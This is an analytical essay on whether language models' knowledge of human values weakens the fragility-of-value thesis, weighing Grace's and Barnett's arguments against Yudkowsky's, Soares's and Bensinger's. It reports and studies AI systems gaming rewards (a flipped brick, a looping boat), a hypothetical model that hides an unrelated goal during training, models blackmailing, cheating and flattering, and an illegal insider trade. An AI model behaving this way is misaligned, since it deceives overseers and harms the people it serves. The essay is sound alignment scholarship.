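# Does Language Models' Grasp of Human Values Count Against the Fragility of Value?

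## The claim that human value is fragile, and how language models came to bear on it

Value fragility is a thesis in AI safety theory. It says that if a very capable machine optimizes the future for a slightly wrong version of human values, the result will be worth almost nothing by human standards. Optimizing here means searching the possible futures for the one that scores highest by the machine's goal, then bringing it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the ideas behind the thesis in blog essays between 2007 and 2009. No machine could then hold a conversation about right and wrong, and the thesis was philosophy about hypothetical machines. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text), which gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions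 although nobody had written out a theory of ethics for it. People who follow the subject have disagreed ever since about how much of the original worry is still justified.

### A wish and what it leaves out

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also score outcomes with a formula. Higher-scoring futures are less likely to be reset, so the future that finally occurs tends to score very high. In the example, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is still inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern-matching, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the formula to favor futures in which she is further from the center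 of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly increasing her distance from the center.

The wisher could rule out futures that scatter the building over a wide area, but then the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky writes a longer wish that also excludes crumbling walls and waiting until the fire is out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. Each exclusion blocks one route and leaves the rest open, and nothing in the pump favors the routes that a human rescuer would think of. The wisher can only imagine a bad ending, notice the dislike it produces, and forbid the event that leads to it. People have no stored rule against blowing up a burning building with their mother inside; they reach that verdict on the spot, from other things they care about. A complete set of exclusions would therefore become a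 table of the wisher's verdicts on every possible course of events.

Her survival is the most glaring omission from the formula, but adding it is not enough. The wisher would rather she were unhurt than badly burned, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a purple monster seized her. The wisher would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would prefer that the dog live too. Yudkowsky then considers the life of a convicted murderer, every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and a mother who has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. Most readers will have some opinion about most of these, but few could have listed them beforehand. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all of the wisher's standards would be safe and would need almost no instructions.

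Yudkowsky also cites a real case from biology. Some early biologists expected that natural selection for small populations would lead to restraint in reproduction. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. The case is good evidence that people overlook solutions that a blind search will find. It is less clearly evidence about how complicated human values are, and for that he turns to an idea from computer science.

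### How long a description human values need

The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it when given no input. Kun (2012), in *The Complexity of Things*, illustrates the idea with two strings of fifty binary digits. One is "10" written twenty-five times, and the other has no visible pattern. Fifty tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to produce either string, with a chance of one in 2^50, so probability alone cannot explain why the first looks more orderly. Program length can, because "print 10 twenty-five times" is a short program and stays short as the string grows, while a program for a patternless string can do little better than copy it out.

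Complexity of value is the claim that human values, like the patternless string, have no short description, so a goal written in a few lines will miss much of what matters. Yudkowsky grants that the description is finite, because a brain is finite, but notes that it could still be long. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky (2013) extends the claim to idealized values, the ones people would hold after thorough reflection on their own thinking.

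The fullest statement of the thesis is in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want). The thesis covers only goals that somebody must write out in full, without the machine observing humans further once it is running. It does not rule out a short instruction to find out what humans value, which the entry classes as a "meta" solution.

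As evidence, the Arbital entry cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The entry argues that the value of freedom does not reduce to happiness, because promoting freedom is a good way to increase happiness only when the options are few. A weak happiness-maximizer, able to change the world only slightly, might well promote freedom. A powerful one would do better by creating an enormous number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer promote freedom.

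A counting argument also supports the claim that human values have no short description, but less strongly than it appears to. At most about one in 2^80 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. But this is a fact about strings drawn at random, and human values came from a particular evolutionary and cultural history that could have left plenty of pattern in them. The entry concedes that no single demonstration rules out every simple proposal. The poor record of such proposals, including Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is stronger evidence for the claim.

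### Why a small error might cost nearly everything

The length of a description of human values is alarming mainly if a goal that is 95 percent right could still fail to secure most of what people want. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it could. He claims that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals.) He does not object to a strange future, and would count a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share as a success. He expects a dull future if the inheritance fails.

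Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all of human value, lacking only the desire not to do the same thing over and over, would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind lacking only the link between feelings and the world would enjoy the sensation of discovery, or of having helped a friend, without ever discovering or helping. Another mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible.

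In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky disputes the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored. He argues that an efficient optimizer explores only while exploring improves its results, and spends more of its time on the best method found so far as the returns fall. Humans, in his view, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved, and a species satisfied by a change in the color of a few pixels would look to us as if it were doing one thing forever. A commenter on the post objected that plenty of people are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), likewise mentions friends who would endorse endless repetition of the best experience. The example of boredom therefore has force only for people who value novelty in this way, and not everyone does.

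The best-known image for the thesis comes from Yudkowsky's 2013 summary. He wrote that getting a goal system 90 percent right does not secure 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine of his ten telephone digits correctly does not reach somebody 90 percent similar to him. In Arbital's version, a machine with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define worthwhile happiness may create none of the value. The telephone comparison goes further than Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, because any wrong digit spoils a call, while he had written that only some single omissions would destroy all value. Telephone numbers also bear no relation to the characters of the people who answer, so there is no reason to expect a near miss to reach someone similar. The dispute is about whether near misses in values behave the same way.

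Definitions vary in strength too. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says that losing a small part of our values leads to results that most of us would find unacceptable, which is much milder than "almost nothing of worth". The stronger wording is at issue here, and it is plausible only under strong optimization. A person who never tires of one song is only tedious, but the result is ruinous when something powerful rearranges everything to suit a goal with a similar gap. Formal accounts of fragility try to explain why two goals that agree on ordinary cases would diverge under strong optimization.

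### Four claims that travel together

Discussions of all this often slide between four claims:

1. Complexity: human values have no short description.
2. Fragility: strong optimization for slightly wrong values yields a future nearly worthless by human standards.
3. Identification: it is hard to obtain a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would.
4. Pursuit: even with such a function in hand, it is hard to build an AI that pursues what the function favors.

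Complexity and fragility are independent of each other. A telephone number is only ten digits long, but one wrong digit makes it useless, while a long recipe may still work after several mistakes. Identifying human values is a separate problem, though it would be easier if they were simple, and the standard for success would be lower if they were robust. Yudkowsky, in *Value identification problem* (2015), describes it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes. Getting a machine to pursue those values is hard for a different reason. According to what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. If that is right, greater intelligence alone does not give a machine good goals.

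Value identification also requires more than understanding. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the essay that did most to bring GPT-4 into this debate, Barnett (2023) argues that an AI might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or stay silent. Solving value identification means having a function that people can consult about any outcome and could, in principle, give to a machine as its goal.

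A language model's knowledge of human values bears most directly on identification, since people can ask the model which outcomes are good. This knowledge doesn't show that values are simple, because a file of many gigabytes that captures them is not a short description. Good answers also don't test fragility, which is a claim about what strong optimization would do with a goal that is slightly off, though they may help to show how far off the goal would be. Little can be concluded about pursuit from what a model knows alone, and its behavior might count for more. In a note added to the wishes essay in 2024, Yudkowsky writes that the essay's point was the complexity of human values, and that within a larger argument this complexity bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, rather than on what it could understand.

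### Where a model's moral answers come from

Developers first pretrain a language model, a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that token's probability before the adjustment, which is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Nobody marks any passage as right or wrong, but it is hard to predict the next line of an advice column, or of a quarrel in a novel, without learning a great deal about what people praise and resent. The same training also equips the model to continue a cruel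 text with more cruelty.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers fine-tune it to make it useful, usually starting with a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. Then they have it produce several responses to the same request, collect judgments from people or another AI model about which is better, and adjust it to make the preferred kind of response more likely. This later training shapes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining, and can add to it. The GPT-4 released to the public in 2023 had been through both pretraining and fine-tuning, so its moral answers are evidence about the two together.

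People cannot judge every response that a model produces during such training, so developers often train a reward model to do it. This is typically a copy of a language model, altered to output a single number, the score r, instead of the next token. Its training data are pairs of responses, each marked with the one the rater preferred. In the usual method, the probability that response A beats response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. It is the closest thing in ordinary AI practice to the formula that the wisher typed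 into the Outcome Pump, though it applies to text rather than to futures.

Barnett judged in 2023 that GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good and which were bad almost as reliably as an average person. If he was right, and later models do it better, how much of the danger that Yudkowsky described has gone away? How much of it always lay in what a machine would pursue, or in what strong optimization would do to a nearly right goal?

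## The critics' case: values can be learned from data instead of written down

Yudkowsky's examples of fragility, such as the mind without boredom, all describe minds that lack some human value. Critics reply that machines learning values from a lot of data are unlikely to have such gaps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the fullest general version of this reply. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, had been making the point since 2019, well before GPT-4.

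### Small errors and missing parts

Grace thinks that setting one component of a person's values to zero is an odd test of fragility, because it shows little about what happens when every component is slightly off, which is the error she expects from a trained system. A person listing values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. Grace assumes that a trained system would be similarly unlikely to leave out a component of human values, which is open to dispute.

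A toy calculation shows why the difference between underweighting a value and leaving it out could matter. Suppose the value of a future is its novelty N multiplied by its pleasure P, and a machine must divide one unit of resources between them. The best division is half and half, which is worth 0.25. A machine that gives novelty slightly too little weight, maximizing N^0.9 × P^1.1, will put 0.45 into novelty and 0.55 into pleasure. That future is worth 0.2475, or 99 percent of the best one. A machine that gives novelty no weight will put everything into pleasure, and the future will be worth zero because N is zero.

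So far this favors Grace, but the mild outcome depends on the machine having learned that the two goods multiply. If it added them instead, with the same slightly uneven weights, it would again put everything into pleasure. A machine can learn every value and still do as much harm as one that missed a value, if it gets wrong how the values combine.

In 2019 Grace also doubted that writing values down by hand would go as badly as the examples suggest, because the examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining how someone more ignorant might slip up. She thought a hundred people who spent a hundred years on a detailed description might get quite close.

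Learned values may not need to match human values exactly. People would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, so human values span a range. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection happened to go. A slightly misaligned AI could therefore hold values that its maker might have reached by another route, and the future it produced would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. Grace replies that anyone who considers this a terrible loss has a problem with futures shaped by other people too, not just with those shaped by AI.

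Grace also describes a wider region of agents whose values are bad but whose circumstances lead them to behave acceptably. Most cruel people do little harm most of the time because they would not benefit from it. Grace expects this region to shrink as agents become more capable. A machine powerful enough to reshape the future would have little to fear from anybody, so incentives offer the least protection in the situation that the fragility thesis describes.

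Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values d. If d need not be zero, anyone arguing for doom has to show that it will be too large, and nobody knows how large is too large. Because training examples are finite, the learned values will differ somewhat from the true ones. More seriously, training might produce a system with some unrelated goal that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act, in which case d could be almost anything. If developers avoid that outcome, Grace thinks d may be very small, since people also learn their values largely from examples and a machine can learn from many more of them. By assuming they avoid it, she sets aside much of the problem of pursuit, where Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty lies.

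She then asks what function could be close enough to human values to survive a great deal of training and still be an absolute disaster. She suggests a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, but clearly doubts that either would qualify. Her last candidate is more worrying. An AI might infer from people's inaction that they want everything to stay much as it is, and crush any effort to improve things. A learner could plausibly make this mistake, because behavior is ambiguous evidence of what people want, but it is unclear whether the error counts as small. The lack of a better example is only weak evidence that none exists, since the biologists who expected animals to restrain their breeding also failed to think of cannibalism.

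In her 2019 version, Grace also questioned the assumption that one machine takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how quickly people correct errors compared with how quickly the systems gain influence. Corporations and political processes already have aims that diverge from most people's, and laws and social pressures restrain them. It was not obvious to Grace that imperfect AI would be worse. She suspected that even the values locked in at the end might produce a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. She acknowledged that this was a guess about the relative size of several effects, which nobody had measured.

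Others took the idea seriously but thought it unlikely to work. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asked whether a powerful enough learner would come to represent human values without anyone labeling them in its data. He estimated about a 10 percent chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would lead to aligned AI.

### A function that people can question

Barnett's 2023 essay uses GPT-4 as its example instead of faces. He grants that nobody at MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His claim is about value identification, and the standard he sets for it is ordinary human judgment. The function that people consult should rate outcomes about as they would, but it need not anticipate what they would conclude after ideal reflection. He defends this standard by citing the wishes essay, which describes the judgments missing from the wish as the ones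 "you would make".

Yudkowsky expected identifying human values to be hard mainly because they are complex, but GPT-4 gave sensible verdicts without anyone having written those values out. It also generally did what users meant when their literal words implied something else. Because it gave its verdicts on request, in words anyone could read, a programmer might be able to use them to specify a goal. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to show a later model an outcome, in text or other media, and treat its verdict as an adequate "human value function".

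There may be no short program that specifies human values from scratch, but a program that can already call a language model needs only one more line, which asks the model what is good. Barnett accepted a similar summary in the discussion under his essay. In Arbital's terms, this would be a "meta" solution, which was always compatible with complexity of value.

Barnett quotes another Arbital entry, from 2017, which describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to us. According to the entry, a recipe for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than a full statement of them, but critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal. A language model is at least a candidate, but it falls well short of the ideal because it judges a verbal description, which somebody has to write and which omits nearly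 everything about a universe.

One participant in a forum thread, *fragility of value vs llms*, went further and proposed installing a trained language model as an AI's utility function, the score the AI tries to maximize. For that AI, understanding human values and holding them would then be the same thing. Another participant objected that language models learn to predict text, so a model might repeat the dominant theory of what humans value even if it had learned that they really value something else.

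### The texts behind the dispute

Much of Barnett's essay concerns whether MIRI's researchers ever thought identification was hard. His main evidence is a Stanford talk by Yudkowsky (2016), *The AI Alignment Problem*. In the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky imagines giving a robot a utility function of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot keeps pouring until the cauldron overflows. Yudkowsky's first explanation is that the robot's function did not quite match ours, because ours also covers a flooded workshop, a dead bystander, whether the result is funny, and so on indefinitely. He adds that the robot can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable, so it never has a reason to stop.

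Later in the talk he tells a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it does this by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it thinks of injecting them with heroin, and once the programmers penalize drugs, it thinks of altering their brains to produce opiates. It may end up filling the galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Barnett takes the fable to show that Yudkowsky regarded badly specified goals as one of the main reasons alignment is hard. The transcript supports this reading, but an AI's ability to give sensible moral answers solves only part of the problem. Yudkowsky blames the molecular faces on hard optimization, which tends to end up at an extreme of whatever it maximizes. At one stage of the fable, the AI also seems to solve new moral problems correctly while it hides plans the programmers would reject.

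Barnett also cites a 2017 talk at Google by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room by following Mickey Mouse's program exactly, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. He then distinguished an AI's goal from its search for actions that score well on that goal. He said most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting the search to what was learned. This is good evidence for Barnett's claim that MIRI expected both to be difficult. Soares also said that in practice programmers would have to build systems that learned human values, which counts against the cruder charge that MIRI expected them to type those values in by hand.

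MIRI's technical agenda, another of Barnett's texts, makes a similar pair of points. It describes an AI that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps test subjects. Adding "without doing anything bad" to the goal doesn't help the programmer, because the phrase relies on shared human knowledge that nobody can write down in full. The agenda compares this to recognizing cats, which nobody can program directly but a system can learn from pictures. It also warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must still be built to pursue it. Its example is that humans use contraception even though they understand what natural selection "intended" sex for.

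The last important text is Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows but doesn't care*. Barnett points out that Bensinger's machine obeys its programmed goal and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant by it, though a casual reader might think it understands an instruction and disobeys. The programmers had to write that goal while the machine was still too simple to understand a word like "friendliness", and by the time it understood, the goal was fixed. GPT-4 makes the most difference to this argument because it could discuss friendliness while developers were still free to retrain it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has acknowledged that the two of them did not expect such ability with language so early.

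Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to obtain a value function about as good as an average person's judgment, and separately hard to get an AI to care about maximizing it. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that obtaining the function is easier than they thought, so they should consider alignment somewhat easier overall. He expressly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the problem of identifying those values is completely solved. He also thinks the soundness of MIRI's present arguments matters much more than whether it was wrong ten years earlier. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reject his account of what they had considered hard.

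To support the argument, he predicted that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as humans do, barring a pause in development, and he was willing to bet on it. He gave no date or test, but offered to work out a precise version with anyone who disagreed.

### The argument step by step

Together, Grace and Barnett supply the parts of a single argument:

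1. Human values are too complex for anyone to write out as a goal, but a system may still learn them from examples. (Conceptual, though the success of learning elsewhere makes it plausible.)
2. Language models have learned ordinary human values well enough to judge outcomes about as reliably as a typical person. (Empirical.)
3. People can obtain those judgments by asking, and the answers reflect what the model has learned. (Empirical.)
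4. So value identification, by the standard of ordinary human judgment, is much easier than it once seemed. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. The errors that remain in the learned values are small and spread out, with no important value missing. (Empirical.)
6. Strong optimization for values that differ from one's own about as much as other people's do would still produce a good future. (Partly a value judgment and partly a prediction.)
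7. So a future optimized for values learned in this way would not be nearly worthless. (From 4, 5 and 6.)

Barnett's argument needs only the steps leading to the conclusion about identification. Someone could accept all of them and still think value is fragile, because a function as good as ordinary judgment might be disastrous to maximize. Grace's case depends on the claims about small errors and about living under other people's values. When she wrote in 2022, her best evidence for the claim about small errors came from pictures.

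Some of the empirical premises are easier to check than others. Barnett relied mainly on everyday experience with GPT-4, but researchers can directly compare a model's judgments with people's. It is much harder to show that the remaining errors would stay small under optimization, because an optimizer would be choosing among futures unlike anything in the training data. A model could agree with people about every familiar case and still rate some strange future far too highly. Nobody has tested what it would be like to live in a future optimized for another human's values, and the record of absolute rulers gives little reason for optimism.

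Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a good goal is available, not how to get an AI to adopt it.

### Goals given in English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents narrow this gap. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory. The language model scores the resident's recorded observations for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him.

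Stating a goal in English avoids a common failure of training by trial and error on a numerical reward, in which the system earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets circled in a lagoon, hitting the same ones repeatedly, and never finished the race. A developer can tell a language agent to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense rules out flipping them.

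Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the same case about agents that learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent, trained to open chests where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful. They argue that a language agent would know that spare keys are useless.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the benefit with numbers. Carlsmith had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI at about 10 percent, the product of four conditional probabilities (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini keep the last figure and lower the other three. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces the total to about 0.05 percent. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter gives about 1.9 percent, nearly forty times as much. The difference comes entirely from how one reads "very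 substantially" and "moderately", so the figures add no evidence to the argument.

The claim that language agents "bypass" the problem of badly specified rewards is also too strong. The agent's goal is in English, but developers have usually specified a reward to train the model that interprets it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that such training can teach a model to tell users what they expect to hear.

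The critics consider the possibility that an advanced model develops goals of its own and secretly works them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They reply that nobody tells the model its outputs control an agent, and that it could carry out a long scheme only by storing the details in files that people can read. They also suggest having a weaker model, such as GPT-4, check each plan for danger. The first part of this reply is out of date, because developers now routinely train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they control. The readable files and the second model remain useful safeguards.

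The critic Yum fears that aligned AI will be easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini stresses in a later reply that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which humans lose control.

### Values absorbed from human text

Since 2025 some critics have gone beyond Barnett's original claim and argued that training on human text shapes what models are disposed to do, as well as what they know. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that present training methods will produce machines with alien preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only genes, which don't record what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts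 every parameter of a network. They think upbringing is a closer comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the troubling incidents listed in the book, in which models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or made antisemitic remarks, are all distinctly human behavior. This is evidence against alien motives, but it gives little support to Grace's argument, which depends on values that most people could live under. Human behavior covers a much wider range, and being recognizably human would not make a blackmailer with unlimited power any less dangerous. Their stronger points are that such behavior is rare in ordinary use and that developers have corrected many faults from one version to the next.

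Garriga-Alonso (2025) goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a state they settle into easily and tend to stay in. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced of this. In one of his examples, an experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal insider trade. Instructions that strongly discouraged such behavior reduced it to nearly zero, and instructions that strongly encouraged it raised it to nearly 100 percent. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. That seems right, but it is better evidence of obedience than of goodness, since a model with settled good values should have refused when the instructions encouraged a crime.

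Models need surprisingly little fine-tuning to follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This fine-tuning is too small to teach human values from nothing, so it probably brings out knowledge that the model already has, as the critics suppose.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that by early 2026 versions of this view were common among people who build and study AI. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind contrasted language models with AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself and which there was no obvious way to teach human values. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention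 Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

Some of the researchers Transformer interviewed or quoted expected the hard part to come later. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected many methods to fail once models reached that point. Amodei, who put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, reasoned that the range of actions open to a system expands enormously when it becomes more powerful than humans. In Yudkowsky's fable, the smile-maximizer also behaved well until it became smart enough to find better ways of producing smiles.

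## The defenders' case: knowing human values is different from pursuing them

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger agree that language models know a great deal about what people value, but they don't think this makes AI much safer. A capable machine has beliefs, which it uses to predict what will happen, and goals, which determine what it tries to bring about. They think GPT-4's moral answers show that it has beliefs about human values, but that we can infer little from those answers about the goals of a more powerful system.

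### The genie that knows

Bensinger's 2013 essay on the genie illustrates how a superintelligence could understand a person's wish, have the power to grant it, and bear them no ill will, yet cause a disaster because it pursues a different goal. The essay opens with someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfill their values and is soon sitting among ashes. The wisher overlooks the possibility of a different goal and concludes that the disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate.

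Bensinger argued that an AI might know what its programmers meant better than they did and still pursue the goal they actually wrote. People who learn that one of their goals came from someone else's mistake do not automatically drop it, and he saw no reason why an AI would. He was answering critics who thought that an AI confused enough to read "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous.

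Bensinger raised seven objections to the obvious remedy of building a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions and then telling it to satisfy our preferences. One was that an early machine may be too simple to understand even the instruction "start understanding what we really mean." Language models have weakened this objection, but another has held up better. A machine that does what it's told can still cause harm in many ways if it doesn't share the unspoken purposes behind the request.

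He did not expect small errors to repair themselves either. A machine that can rewrite itself will try to keep and increase its intelligence, because intelligence helps with almost any goal, while goodness helps with very few. He thought a half-good machine revising its own morals was at least as likely to get worse as better.

Barnett reads Bensinger's essay as saying that the fault lies in how the programmers specified the goal. That reading fits the text, since Bensinger warns that we would lose the world if our account of friendliness were slightly wrong. But the essay's main claim is that understanding something later does not repair a goal acquired earlier, and this applies equally to a machine whose goal came from training and was never written down.

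### What training corrects

In the 2023 discussion under Barnett's essay, Bensinger gave a reason better suited to trained systems. He said reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has bad preferences. A reasoning flaw that damages a model's understanding of human psychology will probably damage its understanding of chemistry and economics too, so training on any of these subjects tends to remove the flaw. But a model can care less about human welfare without being any worse at astrophysics.

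In his example, developers want an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe. Training instead produces one whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which has worked out that making diamonds is the best way to serve that goal for now. It behaves in training just as the intended system would, so training does not select against it.

The commenter 1a3orn replied that developers choose what training penalizes. If half the training examples are about doing the right thing, a wrong preference is penalized as much as a false belief. The feedback also becomes finer as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will be penalized for refusing to lie to Nazis. This refutes the claim that nothing corrects wrong preferences, but it doesn't rule out the pi-calculator, which gives the right answer in every graded example. 1a3orn mainly doubts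 that training would produce such a model. On this view, models acquire the habits that training reinforces and have no hidden tendency to form a long-term plan about pi. The two sides disagree about what training tends to produce, and model behavior when stated values and incentives conflict is better evidence on that question than either thought experiment.

Some participants questioned the distinction itself. One asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not also have them, and what one would expect to see differently if it did. The challenge is fair, because when developers use a language model's predictions to run an assistant, predicting a helpful reply amounts to giving one. The distinction has a clear meaning mainly where predicting preferences and having them could lead to different behavior, as they would in the pi-calculator once it no longer needed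 anyone's approval.

### Why complexity still matters to the defenders

If the difficulty lies in getting an AI to care about human values, it is not obvious why their complexity matters. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky answered that critics had missed a step in his argument. Wishes have a lot of hidden complexity, and so does whatever developers must get into an AI's preferences. Getting anything into those preferences is already unreliable, and it becomes harder and more dangerous when the thing is large. He allowed that a model's understanding of values helps, but only as smooth ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

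Yudkowsky makes the same point more crossly in a note he added to the wishes essay in May 2024. He complains that people were citing the essay as proof that he once expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human values. He points out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that an essay about what AIs can't do would have used an AI as its main example.

Much of the dispute was about who had predicted what. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of, which Barnett had not disputed. Another commenter said the real issue was what machines would understand before they became superintelligent. On that question Yudkowsky's record supports him less well, because he once praised the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But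 Soares warned in the abstract of an early paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them. Both sides can find support in the old texts because those texts treat both understanding human values and getting a machine to pursue them as hard.

A commenter on the wishes essay argued that the complexity of human values makes it harder to get an AI to pursue them. An AI gets its values from some process that nobody knows how to steer toward a specific result, and an unsteered process favors simple goals. Human values are not simple, so the AI is unlikely to end up with them. Another commenter objected that if nobody can steer the process at all, developers will miss a simple target too. A goal that takes only twenty bits to specify is still one of about a million possibilities, so developers will not hit it by luck.

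Complexity therefore matters most if developers can steer, but imperfectly. Suppose they can set each bit of a goal correctly with probability 0.999, and that errors are independent. A ten-bit goal will come out right 99 percent of the time, a thousand-bit goal about 37 percent of the time, and a ten-thousand-bit goal less than once in 20,000 attempts. This is roughly the worry that Yudkowsky describes, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A model that has learned what cruelty is from millions of passages gets thousands of related judgments right or wrong together, because it doesn't acquire them one bit at a time. The calculation also counts any error as failure, which assumes the fragility thesis and needs its own defense.

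### Asking a stranger what is good

Barnett replies to all this with a one-line instruction that calls a language model and asks it what is good. Bensinger answered that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up what is good is also very short, and that nobody thinks it solves any part of the alignment problem. Phoning the local moral philosopher, he added, would not solve it either. Before he would find GPT-4 encouraging, he wanted to see a specific way of using it to solve part of the problem.

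Two commenters thought the comparison unfair to language models. One wrote that the main problem with telephoning a human is that the human is less intelligent than the machine asking for advice. The other wrote that the person on the telephone doesn't know enough about the decision at hand, couldn't absorb that knowledge, and is too slow to keep up with thousands of decisions. A language model built into the system has none of these limitations. It would be more like an adviser as intelligent as oneself who shared one's memory and train of thought.

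These answers deal well with half of the comparison by showing that a model would be a far better adviser than a stranger. But the telephone call also assumes a caller who wants to know what is good and intends to act on the answer, and an integrated model with perfect judgment does not provide that motivation. Barnett thinks such a model at least makes the remaining task smaller, since the AI now only has to care about one particular function, which is simple to refer to.

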